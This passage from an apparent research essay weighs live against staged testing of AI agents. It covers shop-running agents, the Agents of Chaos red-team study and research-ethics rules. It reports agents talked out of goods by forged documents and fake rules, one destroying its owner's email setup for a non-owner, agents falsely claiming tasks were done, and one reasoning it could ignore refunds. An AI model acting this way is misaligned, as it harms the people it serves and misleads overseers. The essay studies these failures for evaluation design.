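| Staged counterpart | Continuous, but the researchers decide them | Depends on the acting and the back story | None, as long as the agent deals only with the staged side |
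| Blocked final request | Real websites react until the block, then nobody does | High until the block | Website operators, and anyone the agent reaches by an unexpected route |
| Replayed records | Recorded or invented | Very high near the original record | The privacy of users and the people they mention |

Blocking final actions works best when researchers know in advance which action could do harm. Staging counterparts also requires them to foresee whom the agent will contact, which UK AISI did not do. Replaying records can reveal behaviour that nobody thought of, provided the behaviour is common enough and the records already contain a similar situation.

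Researchers can also combine the designs. After the software blocks Alex Green's application, a researcher could read the saved copy and reply as the recruiter, asking about the gap in the résumé. The agent would have used a real job site and would still face questions about what it wrote, without taking up a real recruiter's time.

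## Experiments with people who agreed to take part

A researcher who plays a recruiter will mostly ask what researchers expect recruiters to ask. To get less predictable reactions without involving outsiders, researchers can find people who agree to deal with the agent and let them act as they like. Andon Labs first had agents run a small shop in a simulation and then, with Anthropic, gave an agent the same job in an office with real customers.

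### Customers made from a formula

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find wholesalers online, order stock by email, set prices and send a helper agent to fill the machine. When the agent wrote to a real wholesaler, GPT-4o made up the reply, using facts about the business from the web.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, AI bots acted as the customers. Backlund and Petersson describe something simpler. GPT-4o chose a normal price, a normal level of daily sales and a price sensitivity for each product, and a formula did the rest. It was roughly

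$$\text{sales} = \text{normal sales} \times \left(1 + e\,\frac{P - P_0}{P_0}\right) \times \text{adjustments}$$

Here *P* is the agent's price, $P_0$ is the normal price and *e* is the price sensitivity, a negative number. The adjustments cover the weekday, season, weather and variety of products. These customers can't ask for a discount, but they buy less when the price rises. For example, if the machine normally sells 8 cans of cola a day at $2 and *e* is −1.5, a 25% increase to $2.50 reduces sales by 37.5%, to 5 cans.

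Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,217.93 over five runs, counting unsold stock. The one person who tried the task reached $844.05. But some of Sonnet's runs went badly. In the shortest, it treated its deliveries as having arrived before they had, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept being charged, it tried to contact the FBI. If the email had been real, the experiment would have involved another outsider.

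### The same job with customers who talk

In spring 2025, an agent nicknamed Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Its customers were Anthropic staff, who could message it on Slack. Andon Labs restocked the fridge and posed as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails.

The staff immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused to order harmful items, but they talked it into giving discounts, even after it had quoted a price, and into giving some items away. One employee asked for a tungsten cube, apparently as a joke, and others made similar requests. The agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the sharpest fall in the shop's value. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep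 the request in mind. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS that the biggest reason the results differed from the simulation was that human customers could talk to the agent. This is plausible, since the formula that simulated customers could not generate requests, such as the one for a tungsten cube. But the two tests also used different models, and the office shop ran only once. To measure the effect of conversation alone, Andon Labs could have added a second fridge, run by the same agent, whose customers could only buy something or leave.

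In the shop's strangest episode, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah, and the next morning promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When staff pointed out that it couldn't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulation had given some warning of this. Sonnet had broken down in a similar way there and sent messages to the FBI, without any human customer provoking it.

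By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The machines had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). At most sites, users tried to fool the agent several times a day. One agent held a happy hour at which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

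Some of these pranks could have affected outsiders, since recruiting volunteers doesn't protect other people if the volunteers can send the agent to them. A customer who claimed to have a budget of $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and a human reviewer stopped the agent's email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. In another case, users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but the plan failed because a human had to approve every purchase.

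### Bored staff and seventy journalists

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another agent as chief executive. Weeks with losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds. It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks that forcing Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price helped more than the chief executive did.

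Anthropic admits it also helped that the staff who shopped there had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to this rather than to a better shopkeeper, and the profit figures don't show how much.

To find fresh testers, Anthropic lent the shop to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal for three weeks. In an account republished by To Vima, the columnist Joanna Stern writes that the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One exchanged more than 140 messages with the agent until it declared a free-for-all. Another cited an invented company rule and persuaded it to cut every price to zero. The agent also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and ended up more than $1,000 in the red. A newer version with a chief executive lasted until a journalist produced forged minutes of a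 board meeting.

The number of people alone could explain part of the collapse. If each person has an independent 3% chance of finding an argument that makes the agent give everything away, the chance that at least one person finds one is 14% with five people and 88% with seventy. A test with five volunteers would therefore probably miss a weakness that would show up in a busy shop.

Newer agents may be harder to fool. Lichtenberg reports that in 2026 about 25 journalists at Fortune tested an agent called Vendo, which rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. But that is only one forgery, and Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and rushed to order everything the night before the staff needed it.

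### The money so far

Andon Labs has since opened businesses to the public. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) gives early figures for the Stockholm café, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes figures for Andon Market from the news site SFGate. The simulation has also changed, and the table includes the top score on Andon Labs' own leaderboard for Vending-Bench 2.

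| Business | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, early 2025 | A formula | Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into $2,217.93 on average |
| Anthropic's office, spring 2025 | Staff | Lost money |
| Seven office machines, by August 2025 | Staff of AI and related companies | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
| Anthropic's offices, late 2025 | Staff in three cities | Few weeks with losses |
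| Wall Street Journal, late 2025 | Journalists | More than $1,000 in the red |
| Stockholm café, by May 2026 | The public | $5,700 in sales, over $16,000 spent |
| Andon Market, by September 2026 | The public | $100,000 reduced to $60,000 |
| Vending-Bench 2, by September 2026 | Simulated | GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,514.70 on average |

The simulated shops did much better than the real ones, but the businesses differ too much for a fair comparison. For example, the café had high set-up costs, and the only rent for a simulated machine is $2 a day, not San Francisco rent. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make $63,000. Even GPT-6 Astra earned only about a quarter of that.

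Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to improve the simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, unhappy customers can demand refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in six runs of a version in which agents compete, Claude Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54, compared with $655 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

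Agents in the offices had made the opposite mistake and given too much away. Those models were about a year older, which may be the whole explanation. But the setting may also have contributed, since an agent can ignore a simulated customer more safely than a colleague who complains on Slack in front of the whole office.

### A market in colleagues' belongings

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees in San Francisco let agents buy and sell their personal belongings for a week in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, and their agents then haggled on Slack without consulting them. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

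The researchers ran four copies of the market at once with the same people and belongings, but only the deals from one copy counted. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The goods and the owners' wishes were real, whereas researchers can usually repeat a test like this only in a simulation.

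For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, so 28 people are too few to settle whether people notice the difference. The fairness ratings support this conclusion better. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

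The traders were colleagues who would meet again, and one told Claude he wanted people to think of him as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic acknowledges that the participants volunteered and that the market wasn't especially competitive or adversarial. No trader played a role like that of the lying restaurants in Magentic Marketplace, so the two markets test different things.

### Twenty researchers against six agents

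*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which twenty AI researchers volunteered to spend two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents. Of the six agents the paper names, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, a lasting memory and access to the chat service Discord. It could run any command on its machine and rewrite its own instructions. Each agent had an owner, the person who had set it up and was supposed to be in charge. Much of the testing was about whether anyone else could get the agent to work for them.

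They often could. In one case, a researcher who didn't own Ash gave it an invented password to keep secret. Ash revealed that the secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but when she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" option. It checked that she really wanted this, then did so and lost access to its mail. Ash had destroyed something belonging to its owner to please someone else, and it hadn't properly checked that the secret was gone.

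The researchers describe eleven such case studies. Agents revealed sensitive information and accepted an impostor as their owner. Some got stuck in loops that wasted computing resources, and people could overload agents until they stopped working. Agents passed unsafe practices and damaging accusations to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise.

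The paper also describes five failed attempts. Agents recognised a broadcast message as an attempt to make them break their rules, refused to help fake the sender of an email, and refused to tamper with data directly. They also rejected an attempt at manipulation and, in one case, coordinated with each other about suspicious requests.

Shapira and colleagues argue that a single concrete example is enough to prove that a vulnerability exists, which is Mook's point about what can happen. Their cases can't show how often agents fail, and weren't intended to. The agents' software, OpenClaw, comes with a warning that it isn't meant for several users and that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent's chat channels. The researchers ignored this advice, and following it would probably have prevented some of the breaches. The breaches are therefore partly failures of the set-up,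 but they are still relevant to anyone who installs such software without reading the warnings.

The study also shows little about what agents do unprompted. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents kept asking for instructions even when told to act independently. Before a software update on 10 February, the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run.

The agents could reach outsiders mainly by email. Before the open testing began, the researchers gave the agents the names of other lab members and told them to send each one a greeting. The agents had to find the addresses themselves, and sometimes failed and needed help. If an agent had guessed an address wrong, the greeting could have reached a stranger, though it would have done little harm. The researchers had not yet invited even the lab members to take part when the greetings arrived. An agent told to answer its email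 when appropriate also kept replying to messages it had already answered, which would have annoyed anyone outside the lab who had written to it.

### Permission from a university and a workshop

Institutions can also agree to a test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents alongside ten human security testers on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It found nine vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid, but it raised more false alarms than the people did and struggled with graphical interfaces.

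Because the university gave permission, agents could be tested on a real network without attacking anyone against their will. But the test was less realistic because the IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious activity that they would normally have stopped. The study is therefore good evidence that ARTEMIS can find vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence that it could exploit them without getting caught.

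A university can give permission for its machines, but not on behalf of a student whose medical certificate is stored on one of them. The student may be affected even if the agent behaves perfectly, because an agent that runs on a commercial model sends whatever it reads to the company that operates the model. Researchers can reduce this risk by excluding machines with sensitive records, or by planting dummy files and telling the agent to stop once it has reached one.

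In the same year, the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, agreed to receive papers written by AI. The Japanese company Sakana AI had built a system that generates a research question, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company submitted three of the system's papers to the workshop. The organisers told reviewers that some submissions might come from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as planned.

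The reviewers were real experts judging what might have been a colleague's work, a situation that is hard to simulate. But people at Sakana had picked the three papers from a larger set, and such workshops typically accept 60 to 70% of submissions. One acceptance in three is below that rate, although three papers are too few to show that the AI's papers were worse than average. The reviewers had also been warned, which may have made them stricter or led them to look for signs of AI.

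### How volunteers differ from strangers

Volunteers can make an agent look better or worse than it would among strangers. AI Village's early donors were fans, and Project Deal's traders were polite colleagues. The office customers and journalists were far more mischievous than most shoppers, and the researchers who attacked Ash knew far more about how agents fail than most people do. Andon Labs concedes that its users' constant attempts to fool the agents may reduce realism, but considers the trade-off right for finding problems.

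Researchers who know how often strangers try to trick an agent can correct for volunteers doing so more or less often, just as they can correct for the share of forged invoices in a simulated market. But the correction works only if volunteers' tricks are as effective as strangers' tricks. A professional fraudster may be much better at deceiving an agent than an engineer trying to get a free snack, and fraudsters don't usually volunteer for experiments.

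Volunteers are also more interested in the agent than most strangers are. The office staff kept thinking up new requests for Claudius. At Andon Market, SFGate's reporter was the only customer on a sunny weekday afternoon. According to Slashdot, another journalist spent time there with a human clerk who had seen two customers in about an hour, and neither had bought anything. An agent could learn to resist every trick that office workers know without learning how to attract customers.

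People also behave differently when they know about the test. A customer who would never cheat a human shopkeeper may persuade Claudius to give away a tungsten cube, because Anthropic is paying for it and wants to see what happens. This resembles the problem Orne found, except that the suspicious subject here is the customer rather than the agent. Researchers could measure the effect by telling some volunteers that an AI runs the shop and others only that the shop is part of a study, then comparing how the two groups behave.

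People who work for an agent can have more at stake than its customers. In August 2026 Luna, the agent in charge of Andon Market, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, which limits the harm. But an employee who needs the job can't treat the experiment as a game, or leave it as easily as a journalist can stop using a vending machine.

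### Agreeing in advance to be surprised

Knowing about an experiment can affect how people behave. Researchers can partly avoid this by asking for consent early and staying vague about the details. A volunteer might agree to let an agent contact them at some point in the next six months, perhaps without revealing that it is an AI. The researchers would list what the agent will never do, such as ask for money or invent a family emergency. Afterwards they would explain what happened and let the volunteer withdraw their data.

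Participants in Project Deal knew that agents would trade for them, but not that some agents were weaker or which of the four markets was real. Anthropic told them after they had filled in the survey. Every agent in the real market ran on Opus, so nobody lost money on an actual sale because of what was withheld.

People will be less on their guard when the study runs longer and the agent contacts them less often. Sakana's three papers were among 43 submissions, so a reviewer who knew this would have given any one paper about a 7% chance of coming from the company's AI. A volunteer who receives 100 emails a week would get 2,600 in six months. If the agent sends one of them, any particular email has about a 0.04% chance of being the agent's, and most people will probably have forgotten about the study by the time the agent's email arrives.

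Studies that ask people to agree to be surprised still have a selection problem, since those who agree are probably more relaxed about AI than those who refuse. A debriefing also can't return the time someone spent answering an agent's questions, such as a whole evening. And volunteers can't consent on behalf of colleagues to whom they forward the agent's email.

Researchers who rely on advance consent also have to stop the agent from contacting anyone else. UK AISI could have recruited software maintainers who agreed that an agent might send them a bad change, but with an open internet connection Mythos 5 could still have sent one to a maintainer who had never heard of the study. Researchers therefore need software that lets the agent's messages through only to people who have agreed to take part.

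## When a live test is worth its risk to outsiders

After its agents broke into real organisations, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Medical and social researchers have already dealt with a similar question, and have long had rules about when a study may involve people who haven't agreed to it.

### People a study affects but doesn't study

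The Common Rule, which governs research on human subjects in the United States, normally requires informed consent and approval by an ethics board. The US health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. This definition fits a drug trial well but an agent study badly, because when an agent emails a stranger, the researchers are usually collecting information about the agent rather than the stranger.

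Ethics boards at two universities considered experiments that involved no agents, and both decided the work wasn't human research. In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu sent the maintainers of the Linux operating system a few deliberately faulty patches (proposed code changes) to see whether reviewers would catch them. The University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* explains that they were studying the patching process, not individuals, and that the university's board agreed this wasn't human research. In 2021 Princeton's board ruled the same way on a study that sent websites questions about privacy law from invented users.

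*The Menlo Report* by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, would extend research ethics to anyone whom computer research could harm, whether or not they are its subjects. It keeps the three principles behind the Common Rule (respect for persons, the balancing of harms and benefits, and justice) and adds respect for law and the public interest. In its terms, people affected indirectly are "secondary stakeholders", who may also have a right to decide for themselves. In an agent test, they would include a software maintainer whom the agent deceives and everyone who later installs the software.

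The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), a leading computer security conference, applied these principles to the Linux experiment after accepting the paper. Its members disagreed about whether the maintainers were human subjects, but had "no doubt" that the experiment had violated the autonomy of secondary stakeholders. They also found that the university's board had ruled only after the experiment, based on too little detail. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, conceding that they had studied the Linux community without appropriate consent.

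The Common Rule covers only research that US federal agencies conduct, support or regulate, so it doesn't apply to many companies' own agent studies or to most studies by a British institute like UK AISI. The Menlo Report is unenforced guidance. Researchers can still use both to judge a live test.

### When a study may go ahead without consent

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an ethics board may waive consent only if the study meets all of these conditions.

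1. It involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If it uses private information that identifies people, it could not practicably use that information in another form.
4. The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
5. The researchers will give the subjects more information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

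The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) shows that boards could still grant such waivers in April 2026. Research poses minimal risk when its harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than in daily life or a routine examination. For computer research, Dittrich and colleagues compare the risk with the problems people meet in normal computer use, such as crashing programs and infected computers.

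A large benefit to society does not make up for failing a condition on this list. A board can't waive consent for a risky study just because the results would be important.

### An email, a patch and a trade

Suppose an agent sends a thank-you note to a programmer who has never heard of the study, as one did to Rob Pike. An odd email is a normal part of daily life, so the risk is probably minimal. The second condition is harder to meet, because researchers could often recruit people who agree in advance to hear from an agent at an unknown time. Researchers can easily debrief the programmer afterward, though that means sending another email.

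The wording of an email can change whether a live test is worth its risk. MediaPost's *Princeton Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that recipients of the Princeton emails included nonprofits and bloggers, and that some feared regulators or a lawsuit. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised and stopped it. His team then wrote to recipients to identify the study and tell them to disregard the earlier email. This was a good debriefing, but a worrying legal question burdens recipients more than a compliment does.

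Submitting a malicious patch as a test is much harder to justify. Maintainers of popular software may see attacks often enough for one more to count as part of daily life. But if they accept the patch, it could reach everyone who installs the software, and those people have no chance to refuse. The University of Minnesota's *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) explains that the researchers hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have been on the lookout. They might have avoided this problem by asking a few project leaders to approve the test and keep it from the reviewers. The conference committee thought that a simulated project would have produced equal or better science with much less potential for harm, in which case the waiver wasn't necessary.

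UK AISI needed a maintainer even less, and it had no obvious reason to seek a waiver because it hadn't planned to contact anyone. Dittrich and colleagues expect researchers to prepare for unlikely but serious outcomes, for example by listing whom to warn. After the incident, UK AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users its agents had dealt with, which served as a debriefing. An attack on a stranger is now foreseeable for any institute that opens such a connection.

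A $10,000 trade on a large exchange comes closest to meeting the conditions. The other party expects to deal with strangers and gets roughly the market price. Researchers can't practicably ask for consent first, because they don't know who will take the order. The Menlo Report allows the owner of a platform to act as a proxy for its users when asking each of them is impracticable, so the exchange could give permission. A debriefing would probably be pointless. The answer changes if the order is large enough to move the price. It also changes if the agent tries to mislead other traders with orders it means to cancel, because it's hard to see how an exchange could agree to its customers being cheated.

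### The argument from commercial release

Supporters of live tests often point out that strangers are already dealing with agents. Their argument runs like this.

1. Companies and private users already let agents write to, buy from and sell to people who never agreed to it.
2. A small live study adds very little to the harm these agents do.
3. Its findings may prevent more harm than it causes.
4. Researchers may cause a little harm to prevent more.
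5. Therefore they may run the study without asking the people it affects.

The first premise is true. The second holds for a study of ordinary agents doing everyday tasks. It doesn't hold for UK AISI's test, because the public can't buy models with their misuse filters switched off.

UK AISI defends something like the third premise when it argues that its job is to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. But the first premise weakens the third. If an agent is already in wide use, researchers can learn a lot from records of that use without running an experiment. A live study adds the most before the agent is released, when nobody is yet exposed to it.

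The fourth premise doesn't follow from what companies do. Even if a hundred companies send a programmer unwanted email, a researcher still doesn't have permission to send more. Readers of Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), which covers the University of Zurich's covert AI comments on a debating forum, had a similar dispute. One suggested the researchers could have justified the study by showing that the forum was already full of automated manipulation. Another replied that outsiders shouldn't get to decide that a community is too rotten for its rules to count.

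An agent's commercial release affects how much harm a study adds, and so whether the risk is minimal. But minimal risk is judged against the risks of daily life, so as agents fill people's inboxes and make daily life worse, the standard permits riskier studies.

### The argument that each email costs little

1. An unwanted email takes a minute or two to read.
2. A cost that small doesn't require consent.
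3. A study that only sends emails imposes only costs of that size.
4. Therefore such a study doesn't require consent.

The burden on outsiders adds up across studies, even if each researcher judges the burden of their own study correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 research groups each let an agent send 300 emails a year, and that each email takes its recipient two minutes. That makes 150,000 emails and 5,000 hours a year. If a third of the emails go to the same 500 well-known programmers, each of them gets 100 a year, or about two a week. Agents tend to find people with public work and easily found addresses. Under the Menlo Report's principle of justice, researchers may not choose people for convenience and should spread the burden fairly. A shared list of people who don't want to hear from agents would help, but only if every group used it.

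The third premise also fails when an email creates work for its recipient. A lawyer quoted in Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021) had practised privacy law for more than a decade but would still have needed to do research to answer the Princeton questions. He expected many businesses to pay for outside counsel. To use invented figures again, if 1,000 websites each bought two hours of advice at $400 an hour, they would spend $800,000 in total.

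Small interventions can also damage trust. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts only four patches in the Linux experiment, one of them valid. But when a later project by the same group revived the controversy, the Linux community began reverting and re-evaluating 190 of the researchers' other patches. Mishcon de Reya's *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* raises a similar worry that the Princeton study may have made it harder for real people to exercise their data rights. A website owner who gets a fake request may take the next real one less seriously.

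### The argument from growing capability

1. A more capable agent is better at recognising simulations and more likely to do things that nobody thought to simulate.
2. A wrong decision about a more capable agent can do more damage.
3. Therefore live tests become more valuable as agents improve.

This is a good but incomplete argument, because the same abilities make a failed test more harmful. For example, an agent must be able to hold a conversation to talk a maintainer into accepting malware. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call the ability to pursue goals with little supervision an "impact multiplier". They mean AI's effects on society in general, but the term also fits a live test.

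Live testing becomes more worthwhile only if the value of what researchers learn grows faster than the harm to outsiders. Researchers therefore have to compare the two again for each new model, which UK AISI admits it did too slowly.

### A rule for choosing between live and staged tests

The comparison should be between a live test and the best available hybrid, not between a live test and no further testing. A live test is better only if

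$$e\,(c_{\text{live}} - c_{\text{staged}})\,L > n\,p\,h$$

Here *e* is the probability that a sealed test leads to a wrong decision, such as releasing a dangerous agent, and *L* is the loss from a wrong decision. The two *c* terms are the shares of these wrong decisions that a live test and a staged test would correct. On the right, *n* is the number of live runs, *p* is the chance of an incident per run, and *h* is the average harm to outsiders per incident. The formula assumes that the staged test harms nobody and that both tests cost the same to run.

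All the numbers in this example are invented, though the incident rate and the number of runs are close to UK AISI's. The sealed test is wrong with probability 0.10. A live test would catch 60% of those errors and a staged test 45%. There are 120 live runs, each with an 8% chance of an incident. The extra chance of correcting a wrong decision is

$$0.10 \times (0.60 - 0.45) = 0.015$$

and the expected number of incidents is 120 × 0.08 = 9.6. Since 9.6 / 0.015 = 640, the live test is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than 640 times as much as one incident.

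If the average incident costs outsiders $5,000 in lost time and repairs, a wrong decision has to cost more than $3.2 million for a live test to be worth its risk. A company about to give an agent to millions of people could easily have that much at stake, but a researcher testing whether an agent can run a snack shop probably doesn't.

Comparing the live test with the sealed test alone would have given a threshold of 9.6 / 0.06 = 160, because it would count catching errors that a staged test could also catch as a benefit of the live test. This mistake makes live access look four times as attractive as it is.

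### How the threshold moves

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | A wrong decision must cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | 640 incidents |
| The sealed test is wrong 20% of the time | 320 incidents |
| The live test catches 80% of errors | 274 incidents |
| The staged test catches 55% of errors | 1,920 incidents |
| Each run has a 1% chance of an incident | 80 incidents |
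| There are 30 live runs | 160 incidents |

Raising the share of errors the staged test catches by ten percentage points triples the loss needed to justify a live test. If the staged test caught 60% of errors, no loss would be large enough to justify a live test. Improving the staged test can therefore be a better use of money than arguing about the risks of live access.

The row with 30 runs is optimistic because a shorter test would probably catch fewer errors, and the same applies to ending the test at the first incident. If the runs were independent and happened one at a time, stopping there would mean about one incident instead of 9.6, and the threshold would fall to about 67. But the test would end after 12 or 13 runs on average. That may be enough if the incident itself answers the question, but it is too few to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs.

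Staged tests carry some risk too, because some that were supposed to be sealed turned out to be connected. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs in 141,006. At that rate, 120 staged runs would produce about 0.005 incidents on average. Subtracting this from 9.6 doesn't change the threshold, which is still 640 to the nearest whole number.

A more capable agent can make a live test both more informative and more dangerous. With an incident rate of 3%, about what UK AISI saw with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rule's threshold is 240. Suppose another agent causes errors in the sealed test twice as often and has an incident rate of 21%, like Mythos 5. The live test would catch twice as many of those errors, but the threshold would rise to 840.

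Researchers know least about the average harm, and a rare disaster can account for most of it. If one incident in a thousand cost $1 billion, perhaps because malicious code got into widely used software, the average would rise from $5,000 to about $1 million. A wrong decision would then have to cost more than about $640 million for the live test to be worth its risk. Ten incidents that did little damage provide almost no evidence about how likely such a rare disaster is.

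Researchers should also lower their estimate of a live test's benefits, because a study that outrages people may never produce usable results. Wu and Lu withdrew their paper, and the Princeton team deleted every response it had received. The Zurich researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

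### The objection that rights don't add up this way

The rule treats taking an hour of a stranger's time as a harm that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The Zurich researchers, whose accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, defended their study in the same way. ZME Science's *University of Zurich researchers secretly deployed AI bots on Reddit* quotes their view that the study's potential benefits "substantially outweigh its risks". They also thought that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

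The bioethicist Samia Hurst rejects this kind of reasoning. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she argues that taking part in a study is a service to the researchers, so people must know about the risks, even low ones. On this view, a researcher who uses people without asking wrongs them even if the study does them no harm. The waiver conditions partly reflect this view, since they require protecting subjects' rights and welfare as a separate condition from limiting risk.

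Large stakes make the objection more pressing. If a wrong decision could cost $10 billion, the rule in the invented example would allow a live test expected to do almost $150 million of harm to strangers. Some people will accept that, but others will conclude that the rule is flawed because it lets researchers impose so much harm on people who can't refuse.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the victims of a bad release are outsiders too. They never agreed to meet a dangerous agent, and a sealed test that misses the danger doesn't protect them. This is the best reply to Hurst, but its strength depends on who runs the test. An outside evaluator would be harming strangers to prevent harm that a company might do later, and many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A company that makes the agent is responsible for both harms, but it may be able to delay the release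 until a staged test gives a clear answer. In that case, *L* is the loss from waiting, which may be far smaller than the loss from a disastrous release.

Compensating outsiders for harm would help a little. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. At present, researchers get the findings while strangers bear much of the risk. If researchers had to pay for the damage, they would have a reason to estimate it honestly. But money is a poor remedy for having been deceived, and a maintainer may reasonably say that no payment would have persuaded them to take part.

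Researchers can respect both views by applying the rule only to tests that have consent or would meet the conditions for waiving it. The rule would then apply to a small trade on an exchange, but to a thank-you email only if volunteers couldn't take the stranger's place. A malicious patch sent to an unwitting maintainer would be ruled out, whatever the value of *L*. This is harder to accept when the stakes are extreme, since deceiving one maintainer seems a small harm compared with a catastrophe. But the argument for an exception holds only if the live test would reveal a catastrophic risk that a staged one would miss, and UK AISI was able to reproduce its agents' attacks with simulated maintainers.
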